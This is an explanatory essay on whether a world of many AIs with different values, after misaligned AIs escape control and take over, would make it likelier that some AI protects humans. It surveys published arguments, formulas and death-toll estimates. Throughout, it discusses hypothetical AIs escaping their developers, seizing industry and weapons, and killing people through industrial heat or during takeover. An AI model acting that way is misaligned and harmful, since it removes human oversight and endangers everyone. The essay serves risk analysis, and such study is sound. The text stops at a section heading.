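# Whether many AIs with different values make it likelier that some protect humans

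## The question and what has to be true for the hope to hold

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every task, and some researchers fear that such systems could escape human control and end up running the world. Much of the writing on that danger is about a single AI. But many developers are building AIs, using different data and methods, so some people hope that among many AIs that no longer answer to anyone, at least one might place some value on human life and protect people from the rest. Researchers disagree about how well founded this hope is.

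Suppose ten developers have each built an AI more capable than any human organisation. All ten AIs have escaped their developers' control, and together they hold the power stations, factories and weapons. Nine are indifferent to people, and the tenth cares about them a little. Do people survive?

The case has no answer as it stands, because the outcome depends on what exactly the tenth AI cares about, how much of the world's industry it owns, what it can do to stop the other nine, and how many people are still alive when it acts.

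### The terms of the debate

An AI's value system consists of the things it pursues for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else or because someone told it to. Before the car, most horse owners fed their horses as a means to getting work done. Nate Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the horses still around are there because some people enjoy having them. An AI that feeds human technicians because it needs them is like the owners of working horses, and it will stop feeding them when robots become cheaper.

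A caring AI values the welfare or survival of humans for its own sake, even if only slightly. An indifferent AI gives humans no weight, positive or negative, and harms them only as a side effect or as a means to something else. A hostile AI would act to destroy or harm humans, either because it wants to or because it gains by doing so. An indifferent AI can become hostile without any change in its values if circumstances let it gain by attacking people.

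Misaligned AIs have aims that go against what their developers intended, but they may still care about people. For example, an AI that was supposed to obey its developer might instead gather power for its own projects while preferring that nobody starve. The hope that some AIs would protect humans depends on AIs like this.

Takeover here means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, as in Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt excludes cases in which humans sold the power in deals that the AIs largely honoured, and cases in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of it.

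The last two terms, unipolar and multipolar, come from a draft paper by the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein on how many superintelligences (AIs far beyond human ability) to expect. They call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do, whether by cooperating or by fighting. More loosely, a world is unipolar when one AI holds decisive power and multipolar when several independent AIs each hold some. A world where ten thousand copies of one AI hold decisive power is still unipolar if they all follow the same plan.

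### Why an indifferent AI would be expected to kill people

Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would still take the Earth's energy and matter, because more of both helps with almost any goal. People depend on these resources, so they would die even though the AI never aimed to kill them. His post is for readers who suspect that such an AI would leave people alone and mine asteroids. He answers that it could take resources from both the Earth and the rest of the solar system, wherever collecting them yields more than it uses up.

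How fast this could happen depends on how fast industry grows once machines do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The industrial explosion* that fully automated factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar pace using the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. It concludes that physical output, which now takes decades to double, would double roughly every year.

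Growth at that pace runs into heat. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up warming its surroundings, whatever the fuel. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the effect on a planet by setting the heat that its surface receives equal to the heat that it gives off. If $T_0$ is the surface temperature without industry, the warming $\Delta T$ follows from

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{4}{1-A}\,\frac{Q}{S}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

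where $Q$ is industry's waste heat per square metre, $S$ is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and $A$ is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3 for the Earth. Today $Q$ is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible beside the greenhouse effect.

Balbi and Lingam take their danger thresholds from earlier research. Warming of 12 degrees could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and other placental mammals, and at 42 degrees the planet could begin to lose its water. By the equation, 12 degrees of warming requires roughly 1,000 times today's energy use, and 42 degrees requires roughly 4,300 times. A thousandfold increase would take about 350 years at 2% growth a year, which is about the average since the industrial revolution, or ten years if energy use doubled every year. Between three and four more doublings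 would bring the surface to the boiling point of water, which *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the Kelvin limit.

These dates assume that energy use grows as fast as output and that nothing interrupts the growth for a decade. Both assumptions are generous, but even with a doubling every three years, a thousandfold increase would take only thirty years.

An AI could avoid much of the heat by running on sunlight that already falls on the Earth, since solar panels warm the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. But to collect 1,000 times today's energy use, perfectly efficient panels would have to cover about an eighth of the Earth's surface, an area equal to more than two-fifths of all land. Real panels would need several times that area, leaving little land for farms.

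Living matter is fuel as well. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day, though he warns that he has not checked the sum in years. That gain is small enough to motivate only an AI with no reason to spare living things, which is the kind of AI he describes. He adds that an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere) would freeze the Earth without touching it. He also notes that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI that leaves them free risks facing a rival.

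A commenter on the post objected that taking people apart for their atoms would require nanotechnology that may never exist. The objection has some force against that scenario, but the heat scenario doesn't require such technology.

The by-product account applies only if AIs hold all the power and have no motive to spare anyone. Greenblatt, who thinks human extinction unlikely after a takeover, agrees that everyone would die under those conditions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied at length to Soares's post, thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible cause of death than the Dyson sphere. But he thinks pure indifference is less likely to cause human deaths than war between AIs, killing by weaker AIs during a takeover, or AIs whose particular preferences leave no room for people. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the AIs in charge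 would be indifferent and what else they might be doing at the time.

### Five conditions

In the case of the ten AIs, people are protected only if five things are all true. First, at least one AI cares about people. Second, it cares in a way that people would recognise as protection. Third, it keeps some power. Fourth, it can block the harm or strike a deal that prevents it. Fifth, when it acts, people still exist, or there are records good enough to restore them.

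The number of AIs most directly affects whether any of them cares about humans, since each additional AI is another chance if its values are really separate from the others'. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the extra chances matter. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a thousand AIs are no help if they all care about slightly different strange goals.

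An AI's care for humans might also take a form they wouldn't want. People who want to conserve nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI fond of humans might alter humans in the same spirit. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. It might scan all human brains into a simulation and leave them there, so that whoever first masters the simulated world rules it permanently. They offer these as illustrations of the many ways to care a little, not as predictions.

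A commenter on Soares's post describes a kind of care that looks safer. An AI whose values grew out of human culture might respect the boundaries of any existing being, whether human or octopus person, without being especially fond of either. Such an AI would leave living people alone but would have no reason to revive the dead, so the same value could satisfy the first form of the hope, shielding, but not the second, revival.

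Keeping power is hard because the first AI able to attack its rivals has a motive to do so before they can stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three durations: how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AI lags behind the first. The first AI ends up alone whenever

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag time} + \text{defence time}$$

If the lag runs to months while attacks and defences take days, the leader nearly always wins. One set of probabilities for such a case, chosen purely for illustration, gives at least a 92% chance of a single winner. If the ten AIs had equal odds in such a contest, the caring one would survive one time in ten, and people would be no better off than with one AI from the start.

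Suppose instead that the ten AIs coexist, each with a tenth of all industry, and the caring AI shuts its tenth down to protect the climate. This achieves almost nothing, because heat spreads through the atmosphere they all share. The other nine, whose industry doubles every year, reach the thousandfold mark about eight weeks later than all ten would have. Greenblatt points out more generally that if even some of the AIs want fast industrial growth, it happens unless the AIs coordinate or others fight to stop it. The caring AI therefore needs either the means to stop the others or something to offer them. It also has to raise the subject of protecting humans. A commenter on Soares's post imagines AIs that agree on how to split the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

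An AI that cares about humans and meets every other requirement may still act too late to save them. According to the Redwood Research notes, a takeover might itself kill most people or almost none, depending on whether mass killing makes it likelier to succeed, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe humanity as a possible "civilian casualty" of fighting between AIs, even if many of the AIs are on humanity's side. What a caring AI could do for people who have already died would depend on whether their bodies, genomes or brain scans survive.

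An additional AI might care about humans, but its arrival might also set off fighting among the AIs. So the number of AIs isn't enough, on its own, to determine whether some are likelier to protect humans.

### Survival, welfare and control

People who argue about these scenarios often have different outcomes in mind. A reader of Soares's post said they were unsure whether "P(doom)", the usual name for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, means the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general. At least three outcomes need separate names: some humans survive, humans live well, and humans steer the future, meaning that what happens to the Earth and beyond depends on what they decide.

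Humans could survive and still be left with very little. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very weak preference for keeping humans alive might still boil the oceans and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He counts scanning as death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. He says the same of rewiring people's brains to make them approve of the AI, though a looser definition would count both as survival.

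A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each living human it kills, gains 10 points for each star it hands over to humans and gains 1,000 for each star it keeps. He thinks such an AI is very unlikely. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain by keeping eight million stars, so it would slow its industry down to spare them. But it would give them no stars, because it gains more by keeping each one. Everyone would live, perhaps quite pleasantly, but humans would have no say in what becomes of the universe.

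Much of the heated disagreement is also about control. In the exchange beneath his post, Soares says he has not thought much about alien zoos or spare asteroids because they matter little next to securing the wider universe for good ends. Another participant answers that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that a warning of near-certain death ought to be true in the ordinary sense of the word. Both can be right, since they are talking about different losses. A takeover ends human control by definition, but a caring AI might still preserve human survival, possibly welfare, and at the very best a share of control. Yudkowsky and Soares allow in their supplement that if developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, the good ones might obtain a tenth of the universe for humans.

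### Who holds which view

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closest to the simple version of the hope. They tentatively judge that humans are safer with many superintelligences than with one. Greenblatt and Christiano emphasize more that even slight care for humans could be enough, because sparing them requires so little of the AIs. Greenblatt guesses that if AIs took over, about half of all living people would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be around 25%.

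Yudkowsky and Soares hold that adding more AIs changes nothing as long as nobody can make any of them care in the right way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. That figure covers every step leading to extinction, including whether a takeover happens, so it is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's.

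Some of the same people also give reasons to think that more AIs make matters worse. Christiano names war between AIs as the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Greenblatt writes that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from killing on a massive scale, for instance with a pandemic.

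## The case that more value systems give humans more chances

The simplest version of this argument is in *Given one AI, why not more?*, a question posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. The asker imagines a threshold of capability above which an AI could wipe out humanity. If only one AI crosses it and tries to do so, people have practically no chance. If other AIs have crossed it too, one of them might side with humanity, and the asker wonders whether one would be enough to save everyone, given that one is enough to kill everyone. The asker therefore suggests that once one AI has crossed the threshold, or is about to, people should push more AIs over it.

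The asker adds that an AI that seems friendly might be lying or might change later, so people would want others as insurance. The asker also thinks stopping the other AIs from catching up would take too many resources for too little benefit. Someone replied that the benefit would be enormous if stopping them lowered the odds of extinction. That reply seems right, because the asker's argument about resources works only if holding the other AIs back would not make people safer.

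Another objection was that nothing has a probability of exactly zero. The asker accepted this and restated the argument, saying that it works as long as a benevolent AI is likelier to exist than people are to survive a single malevolent one. But a benevolent AI also has to succeed. If there is a 10% chance that one exists and a 5% chance that it then prevails, it adds only half a percentage point to people's chances of survival. The argument is most persuasive when the first AI is hostile, since people then have little to lose. If the first AI really is friendly, each additional AI endangers people who were already safe.

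The most detailed answer in the thread accepts the idea with conditions. It points out that AIs, like humans, face the risk that someone will build a new AI whose aims conflict with theirs. They are secure only once a coalition can prevent anyone in the world from building a dangerous rival. For humanity to survive, at least some members of that coalition must care about people, and the coalition must form before humanity is destroyed or while a backup exists from which to restore it. According to the answer, more AIs with "somewhat independent non-negligible chances of caring about humanity" would help, all else equal. Its writer still thinks that releasing more AIs is probably a bad strategy, partly because any new one might destroy humanity.

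On this account, an AI that cares about humans can protect them without defeating the other AIs, as long as it has a place in the coalition that ends up in charge and enough influence there to affect how the coalition treats humans.

### The chance that at least one AI cares

Let $p$ be the chance that any one AI cares about people, and let $N$ be the number of AIs. Each AI then has a chance of $1-p$ of not caring. If the AIs are independent, so that learning one AI's values tells you nothing about another's, the chance that none of them cares is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $N$ times. In every other case at least one cares, so

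$$P(\text{at least one cares}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| Number of AIs | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

If each AI has an independent chance $p$ of caring about humans, and $p$ is 10%, seven AIs are enough for a better-than-even chance that at least one cares. At 1% it takes 69, and at one in a million it takes almost 700,000. While the number of AIs, $N$, is small compared with $1/p$, the chance grows roughly in proportion to $N$. After that, each additional AI adds less. At 10%, the second AI adds nine percentage points, the tenth adds about four and the fiftieth adds less than a tenth of a point.

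The same reasoning applies if the AIs have different chances of caring, but the chance that none of them cares is then the product of each AI's own chance of not caring. A single AI with a 50% chance of caring helps almost as much as seven AIs with a 10% chance each. So a developer who greatly improves the odds for one AI might do as much good as several new developers who only add more AIs.

$N$ has to count value systems, so a million copies of one AI count only once. A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggests making up for a shortage of distinct AIs by running variants of one AI that differ in objectives, location, computing power and authority. The commenter concedes that these variants might collude or fail in the same way.

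### Ten, a hundred or ten thousand AIs

A LessWrong user called 142857 takes the idea further in the post *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*. The title is a response to John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies*, which borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens about asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applies the joke to plans that rely on one powerful AI to restrain another. The user wonders whether such a plan would look more promising with enough AIs.

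The post assumes that an AI has a reasonable chance of turning out aligned without anyone having solved the problem of how to align it. Aligned here means that the AI wants what humans want, which is much more than caring about them slightly. If developers created many different AIs at the same time, a few would be aligned and most would not. 142857 asks readers to rank four scenarios, in all of which the AIs have about the same cognitive power:

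- one AI with a 10% chance of being aligned
- 10 AIs, of which 1 is aligned
- 100 AIs, of which 10 are aligned
- 10,000 AIs, of which 1,000 are aligned

In the first scenario, alignment is left to chance, whereas in the other three the number of aligned AIs is fixed in advance. Fixing the number makes the ten-AI scenario look safer than it would be in practice, because if ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there would be a 35% chance that none of them was. The larger scenarios are more realistic, since among 100 such AIs, at least five would be aligned about 98% of the time, and among 10,000, between 940 and 1,060 would be aligned about 95% of the time.

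Aligned AIs make up a tenth of the total in all three of the larger scenarios, but 142857 argues that 10,000 AIs are better than ten because the aligned AIs all work towards the same thing. The unaligned ones work towards many different things, most of which are probably not directly opposed to what the aligned AIs want. With ten AIs, the aligned one and its nine rivals each act alone. With 10,000, a bloc of 1,000 aligned AIs faces 9,000 that each act alone, and it might defeat them one at a time or persuade many of them to stay out of its way.

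This depends on the unaligned AIs staying divided. If the aligned bloc stood in the way of all of them, they could ally against it without sharing any goals, and they would outnumber it nine to one. The aligned AIs might not be united either. If each serves the people who built it, and those people are rivals, the AIs may be rivals too.

Still, the members of a protective bloc might not need to agree on everything or each be fully aligned. One LessWrong commenter imagines an AI that wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another that wants to preserve them but increase that capacity. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave their pleasures alone. Because the two AIs are wrong in different ways, people might fare better under both together than under either alone. The formula leaves out this benefit of variety because it depends only on whether some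 AI cares. The benefit requires, though, that the AIs agree on the part that matters most to people, since a compromise between two plans for replacing humanity would not preserve it.

Some readers of the post were not persuaded. One put the chance of survival at almost 10% with the single AI and about zero in the other scenarios. Another feared that a war between aligned and unaligned AIs could be worse than rule by a single unaligned AI.

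### A share of the universe

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people might get a tenth of the universe if developers could make one AI in ten good, though they reject, as it stands, the hope that some of many different AIs would protect humans. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that this outcome would require a great many different AIs, and that the good ones would have to make a deal on humanity's behalf.

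It helps to compare this with building just one AI that has a 10% chance of being good. People would then have a 10% chance of the whole universe and a 90% chance of nothing. Now assume that there are many AIs, that all are equally powerful, and that a deal gives each one a share in proportion to its power. On average people still get a tenth. What changes is how far the result is likely to stray from that average. The standard deviation of humanity's share, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is

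$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If $p$ is 10%, that is 30 percentage points for one AI, about 9.5 for ten, 3 for a hundred and 0.3 for ten thousand.

Having more AIs doesn't increase the share of the universe that people get on average, but it replaces a small chance of getting all of it with a near certainty of getting a tenth. Anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive should much prefer the near certainty, because a tenth would be far more than enough for everyone now alive. But someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to be used for good, and values every part of it equally, has no reason to prefer either.

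The concession covers only good AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as good only if keeping people flourishing is the most efficient way for it, and for any AIs it later builds, to achieve their goals. An AI's early assurances that it cares about people do not meet this standard. An AI that cares slightly about humans might get a tenth of the universe in the same deal and spend almost all of it on something else.

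### Protection from rivalry instead of care

Some people expect many AIs to protect humans even if none of them cares, because each will stop the others from misbehaving. Sam Altman made an early version of this argument when he and others launched OpenAI in 2015. According to the electronics magazine Elektor, he said that humans are protected from a Dr. Evil because most people are good and can contain the rest, and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought this much more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. But his comparison works only if most of the AIs, or the people using them, are good, and in 142857's scenarios nine out of ten AIs are not.

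The science fiction writer David Brin's argument relies less on good character. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argues that people tend to picture AIs as tools of a few giant institutions, as programs that copy themselves everywhere on the internet, or as a single all-powerful machine. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. When he announced the essay in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he wrote that all three can lead only to disaster.

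Brin's alternative is to encourage AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength that compete to catch one another cheating. An AI that exposed another's wrongdoing would earn more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. Brin would give AIs this job because he thinks only they will be fast enough to keep up with other AIs. Each powerful AI would also keep a "soul kernel", identifying software stored in one particular computer, so that people and other AIs could check who they were dealing with and refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check.

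He compares the arrangement to the way lawyers, companies and scientists hold each other to account, and admits he doesn't know whether it would work. Brin (2026) makes the same case in a short essay written in January 2026, where he is sceptical of attempts to teach AIs ethical values because their training data contains countless examples of people ignoring those values.

Rivalry restrains an AI only if its rivals can overpower it. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, a post by the blogger quevivasbien, models this by giving each AI a numerical capability and a chance of turning against people. Suppose three AIs have capabilities of 10, 8 and 7, and the strongest turns. If the other two cannot work together, neither can stop it. A catastrophe is then exactly as likely as the strongest AI turning, so adding more AIs doesn't help unless stronger AIs are less likely to turn. If the other two can combine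 their capabilities perfectly, they have 15 against 10 and win.

In between, the model reduces the combined capability of $M$ cooperating AIs by multiplying it by $M^{-c}$, where a higher $c$ means that they cooperate less well. With $c$ at 0.5, the two AIs have an effective capability of 10.6, just enough to stop the strongest, but with $c$ at 0.6 they have 9.9 and just fail. The model also allows for escaping to be easier than catching, since an AI that plans to break away can hide its intentions until the best moment.

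quevivasbien then runs the model with a range of guesses about cooperation and concealment, and an average chance of 5% that any given AI turns. While the AIs are still fairly similar in capability, ten of them keep the risk of catastrophe at or below 15% with 95% confidence, and 200 bring it to 1% or less. After the AIs have improved for a long time and drifted far apart, even 200 often leave the risk above 10%, because the strongest may be too far ahead for the rest to catch. The blogger concludes that having many AIs is a useful precaution early on but could quickly become less useful.

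The model's exact percentages come from guessed inputs. Its more general result, that having more competitors helps only while the others can together restrain the leader, is more convincing. But the model assumes that developers have already learned how to make AIs serve particular people, and that several AIs won't turn against humans at once and help each other. Neither assumption would hold after a takeover by misaligned AIs.

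Brin's proposal has a similar problem if humans have already lost control. Someone has to decide what counts as misconduct and hand out the rewards, and by then people would have little to offer AIs that control the world's industry. The AIs might still punish theft and violence among themselves, because each of them benefits from that, but they wouldn't necessarily punish an AI for harming people. Rivalry would protect humans only if some AIs had a reason to treat harm to humans as an offence. They might care about humans, or they might find a general rule against attacking anyone easier to enforce than one with exceptions.

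### What the numbers depend on

The formula gives high chances only when the AIs' values are independent, or nearly so. A commenter on 142857's post notes that many people who say there is a 10% chance of alignment mean a 10% chance that all the AIs will be aligned and a 90% chance that none will. In that case, the chance stays at 10% however many AIs there are.

The argument also requires $p$ to be above zero, and high enough for a realistic number of AIs to make a difference. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives some reason to think $p$ is above zero. He writes that AIs pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the enormous body of human writing they first learn from, and that researchers believe later training mostly selects among these motivations instead of creating a new goal. If so, some concern for people could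 well be among the motivations that survive. But he warns that the same writing includes stories in which AIs rebel, and that an AI might equally end up with a power-hungry or paranoid personality. His argument makes it harder to insist that $p$ is zero, but it doesn't show how large $p$ is. And since developers train their AIs on much of the same writing, that writing might raise $p$ while making the AIs less independent.

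Finally, an AI that cares about humans must have enough power to protect them. A reply in *Given one AI, why not more?* suggests that caring AIs may be at a disadvantage. Human values are complicated, so an AI that shares them might find it hard to pass them on to a more capable successor, and might hold back to avoid a mistake. An AI with one simple goal could copy that goal into its successors and advance faster. Elsewhere, 142857 similarly predicts that an AI that stops to solve this problem first will very likely be overtaken. Another participant in the original thread answers that AIs that accept limits for the good of a community find it easier to cooperate, which could make up for some of the lost speed.

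Suppose that each AI has a 10% chance of caring and that each caring AI has a 20% chance of keeping enough power to matter, independently of the others. Then $p$ is effectively 2%. Ten AIs give people an 18% chance instead of 65%, and a hundred give them 87%. Adding AIs still improves the odds, but it takes many more of them to reach the same level. If a caring AI always lost to an indifferent one, however, people would be safe only if every AI cared, and adding a second AI would cut their chances from 10% to 1%.

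## The case that slight care is enough because sparing humans is cheap

How likely an AI is to protect people depends partly on how much of its resources that would take. Only an AI devoted to humans would give up a tenth of everything it owned to protect them, but one with almost no interest in them might give up a billionth. Christiano and Greenblatt both think a billionth or less would be enough, which would make AIs that care enough to protect humans much less rare than they might seem.

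### How little an AI gains by killing people

In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth. The main gain is time. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, so an AI that keeps the Earth habitable has to build more slowly, which he thought would delay it by about a month. The energy from burning the biosphere is negligible by comparison. A very powerful AI could also protect itself against human sabotage using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

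Christiano argued that because an AI would gain so little by not sparing humans, its decision depends on whether it has any preference about them at all. Even a tiny wish for them to survive, or to be gone, would outweigh the resources it would gain. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

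Christiano expects AIs to have some kindness mainly because humans do. By kindness he means caring a little about whatever weaker beings exist and wanting them to get what they want. He estimates that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to this. Anyone confident that AIs will devote less than a trillionth therefore expects them to be a million times less kind than humans, the only advanced minds we have observed.

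He also applies something like the argument from numbers to a single mind. If an AI's values consist of many separate preferences, each adds to the chance that some are kind, as long as they aren't all alike. Training would do little to remove a weak preference for kindness, because it would barely affect the AI's performance. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind.

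Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of evolutionary accidents that machine training won't repeat. For example, early humans traded favours but weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what. Christiano answers that if many different accidents can each produce kindness, other minds are more likely to develop some too. The objection he found most compelling is that evolution shaped human feelings before humans were clever enough to notice when kindness worked against their interests, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. But he thinks this would remove kindness only if being kind made AIs do worse in training. He could see the chance of an AI caring a little being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

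A single example can't show how common kindness is among possible minds, though it makes a figure close to zero hard to defend. Another commenter pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Slight care protects a weaker species only when the stronger one has little to gain by harming it, so the argument depends heavily on whether the estimates of how much AIs would give up by sparing humans are right.

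### What sparing people would involve

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks it would reduce the resources that AIs eventually control by well under a billionth. In a later exchange, he said an AI could keep the delay short by building at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pausing if necessary while it moved people into them, and then continuing.

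Preserving the Earth itself would take more resources than building shelters, but Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning brain scans run as software, might take about a trillionth. He has also written that uploading may save little, because the AI has to round people up either way and most of the loss comes from that delay. After that, he says, giving humans an entire star would use almost no additional resources.

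These estimates assume an AI that already has secure control. A weaker one would have to watch people in case they built a rival AI or found a flaw in its software. In one discussion, a participant imagined an AI able to process $10^{16}$ tokens (fragments of words) in six months. Divided among eight billion people, that is about five tokens per person per minute, which is probably too few to follow what everyone says and writes. If the AI watched only the tenth of people most able to threaten it, it would have about 50 tokens per minute for each.

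A mature AI economy wouldn't have this difficulty. A commenter on Soares's post argued that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would therefore take the largest share of the AIs' resources when the AIs are weakest, which is also when killing people would most help them secure a takeover.

### From slight care to a death toll

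Greenblatt turns this into a forecast by considering three ways a takeover could kill people, starting with industrial growth. He guesses an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

He then allows for a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning that the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15% and raises the product to 72%. The AIs might also not want rapid growth, which improves people's chances a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

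| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that the three causes together kill about 35% of people, which adds another 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about half of everyone alive. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity will die.

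Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. All these numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little. The reader of the Redwood Research notes who imagined an AI that scores points for stars puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, the chance that AIs would care enough falls from 72% to 13%.

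The 85% also includes AIs that would spare people only because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might give them something in return. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would give up a ten-billionth of their resources because they themselves care. That 35% is a better starting point than 85% for estimating the chance that some AI will care about humans for their own sake. Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. If the AIs' own care were the only protection, people would be safe from industrial growth only about 30% of the time.

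### What low costs do for the argument from numbers

If each AI independently has a 35% chance of caring enough, the chance that at least one does is 58% with two AIs and 88% with five. If each has an 85% chance, one AI is already likely to care enough, and adding a second raises the chance to 98%. At the 1% that the sceptical reader allows for care acquired in training, even ten AIs leave the chance below 10%. The number of AIs therefore matters most to people whose estimates are in the middle.

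If protecting humans takes few resources, every AI is more likely to do it, so the hope that some will depends less on there being many AIs. But Greenblatt's guesses are largely about what training does to minds in general. If he is wrong about that, he may be wrong about all the AIs at once, and the formula for independent chances would no longer apply.

Low costs also reduce the power that a caring AI needs. Let $c$ be the cost of protecting people as a share of all the AIs' resources, $s$ the share of those resources that the caring AI owns, and $k$ the fraction of its own resources that it is willing to spend. It can pay the whole cost, including whatever the other AIs lose by sparing people, if

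$$k \times s \geq c$$

If protecting humans takes a billionth of the world's resources, an AI willing to use a thousandth of what it owns for this needs to own only a millionth of those resources. An AI that owns a tenth of them must be willing to use a hundred-millionth of what it owns. An AI willing to use only a billionth can provide the full amount only if it owns everything.

So the slightest care may be enough in a single ruler, but not in one AI among many. That AI would have to care more, unless sparing humans took fewer resources or other AIs contributed. If sparing humans takes a trillionth of all resources, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its own would need to own a thousandth of everything. All these figures depend on the other AIs accepting compensation equal to their losses, and they might demand more.

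### A billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) makes the best-known argument against expecting an AI to spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't send you that money just because he can afford to.

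Yudkowsky argues that trade doesn't solve the problem, because people would have to use the sunlight to make something the AI values more than what it could make with the same light. He also doubts that AIs would be content with less than all of the sunlight. The AIs that earn companies the most money are the ones that persist with hard problems, so if one company stopped at an easygoing AI, others would build more driven ones.

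Readers replied that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Others noted that giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him more than three times his fortune, while humanity is asking for only one planet. But one reader imagined a future AI explaining that if it gave humans the Earth, every earlier generation of AIs would want a planet too.

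Yudkowsky was arguing against a narrower view than some of these replies suggest. He was answering people who believe the Solar System is so big that even AIs with no interest in humans would leave the Earth alone, which Greenblatt and Christiano don't believe either. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep eight billion people alive could do so on 800 gigawatts, counting 100 watts per person. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. So he and Greenblatt disagree much less about how many resources sparing humans would take than about whether an AI would have any reason to provide them.

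Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their book's supplement (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*) that almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones at home, though anyone could with almost no effort. Likewise, an AI would use 800 gigawatts on humans only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power.

They add that sparing the Earth would take some engineering. Collectors between the Earth and the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth, so it would be hard to maintain a gap that followed the planet. The collectors would also give off enough heat to cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. And because the AI starts on Earth, sparing the planet would mean not using the oceans to cool its computers, which would slow it down while distant galaxies moved permanently out of reach. Greenblatt's estimate of the delay already covers most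 of this, but his estimate may be too low.

### Whether slight care means a small share

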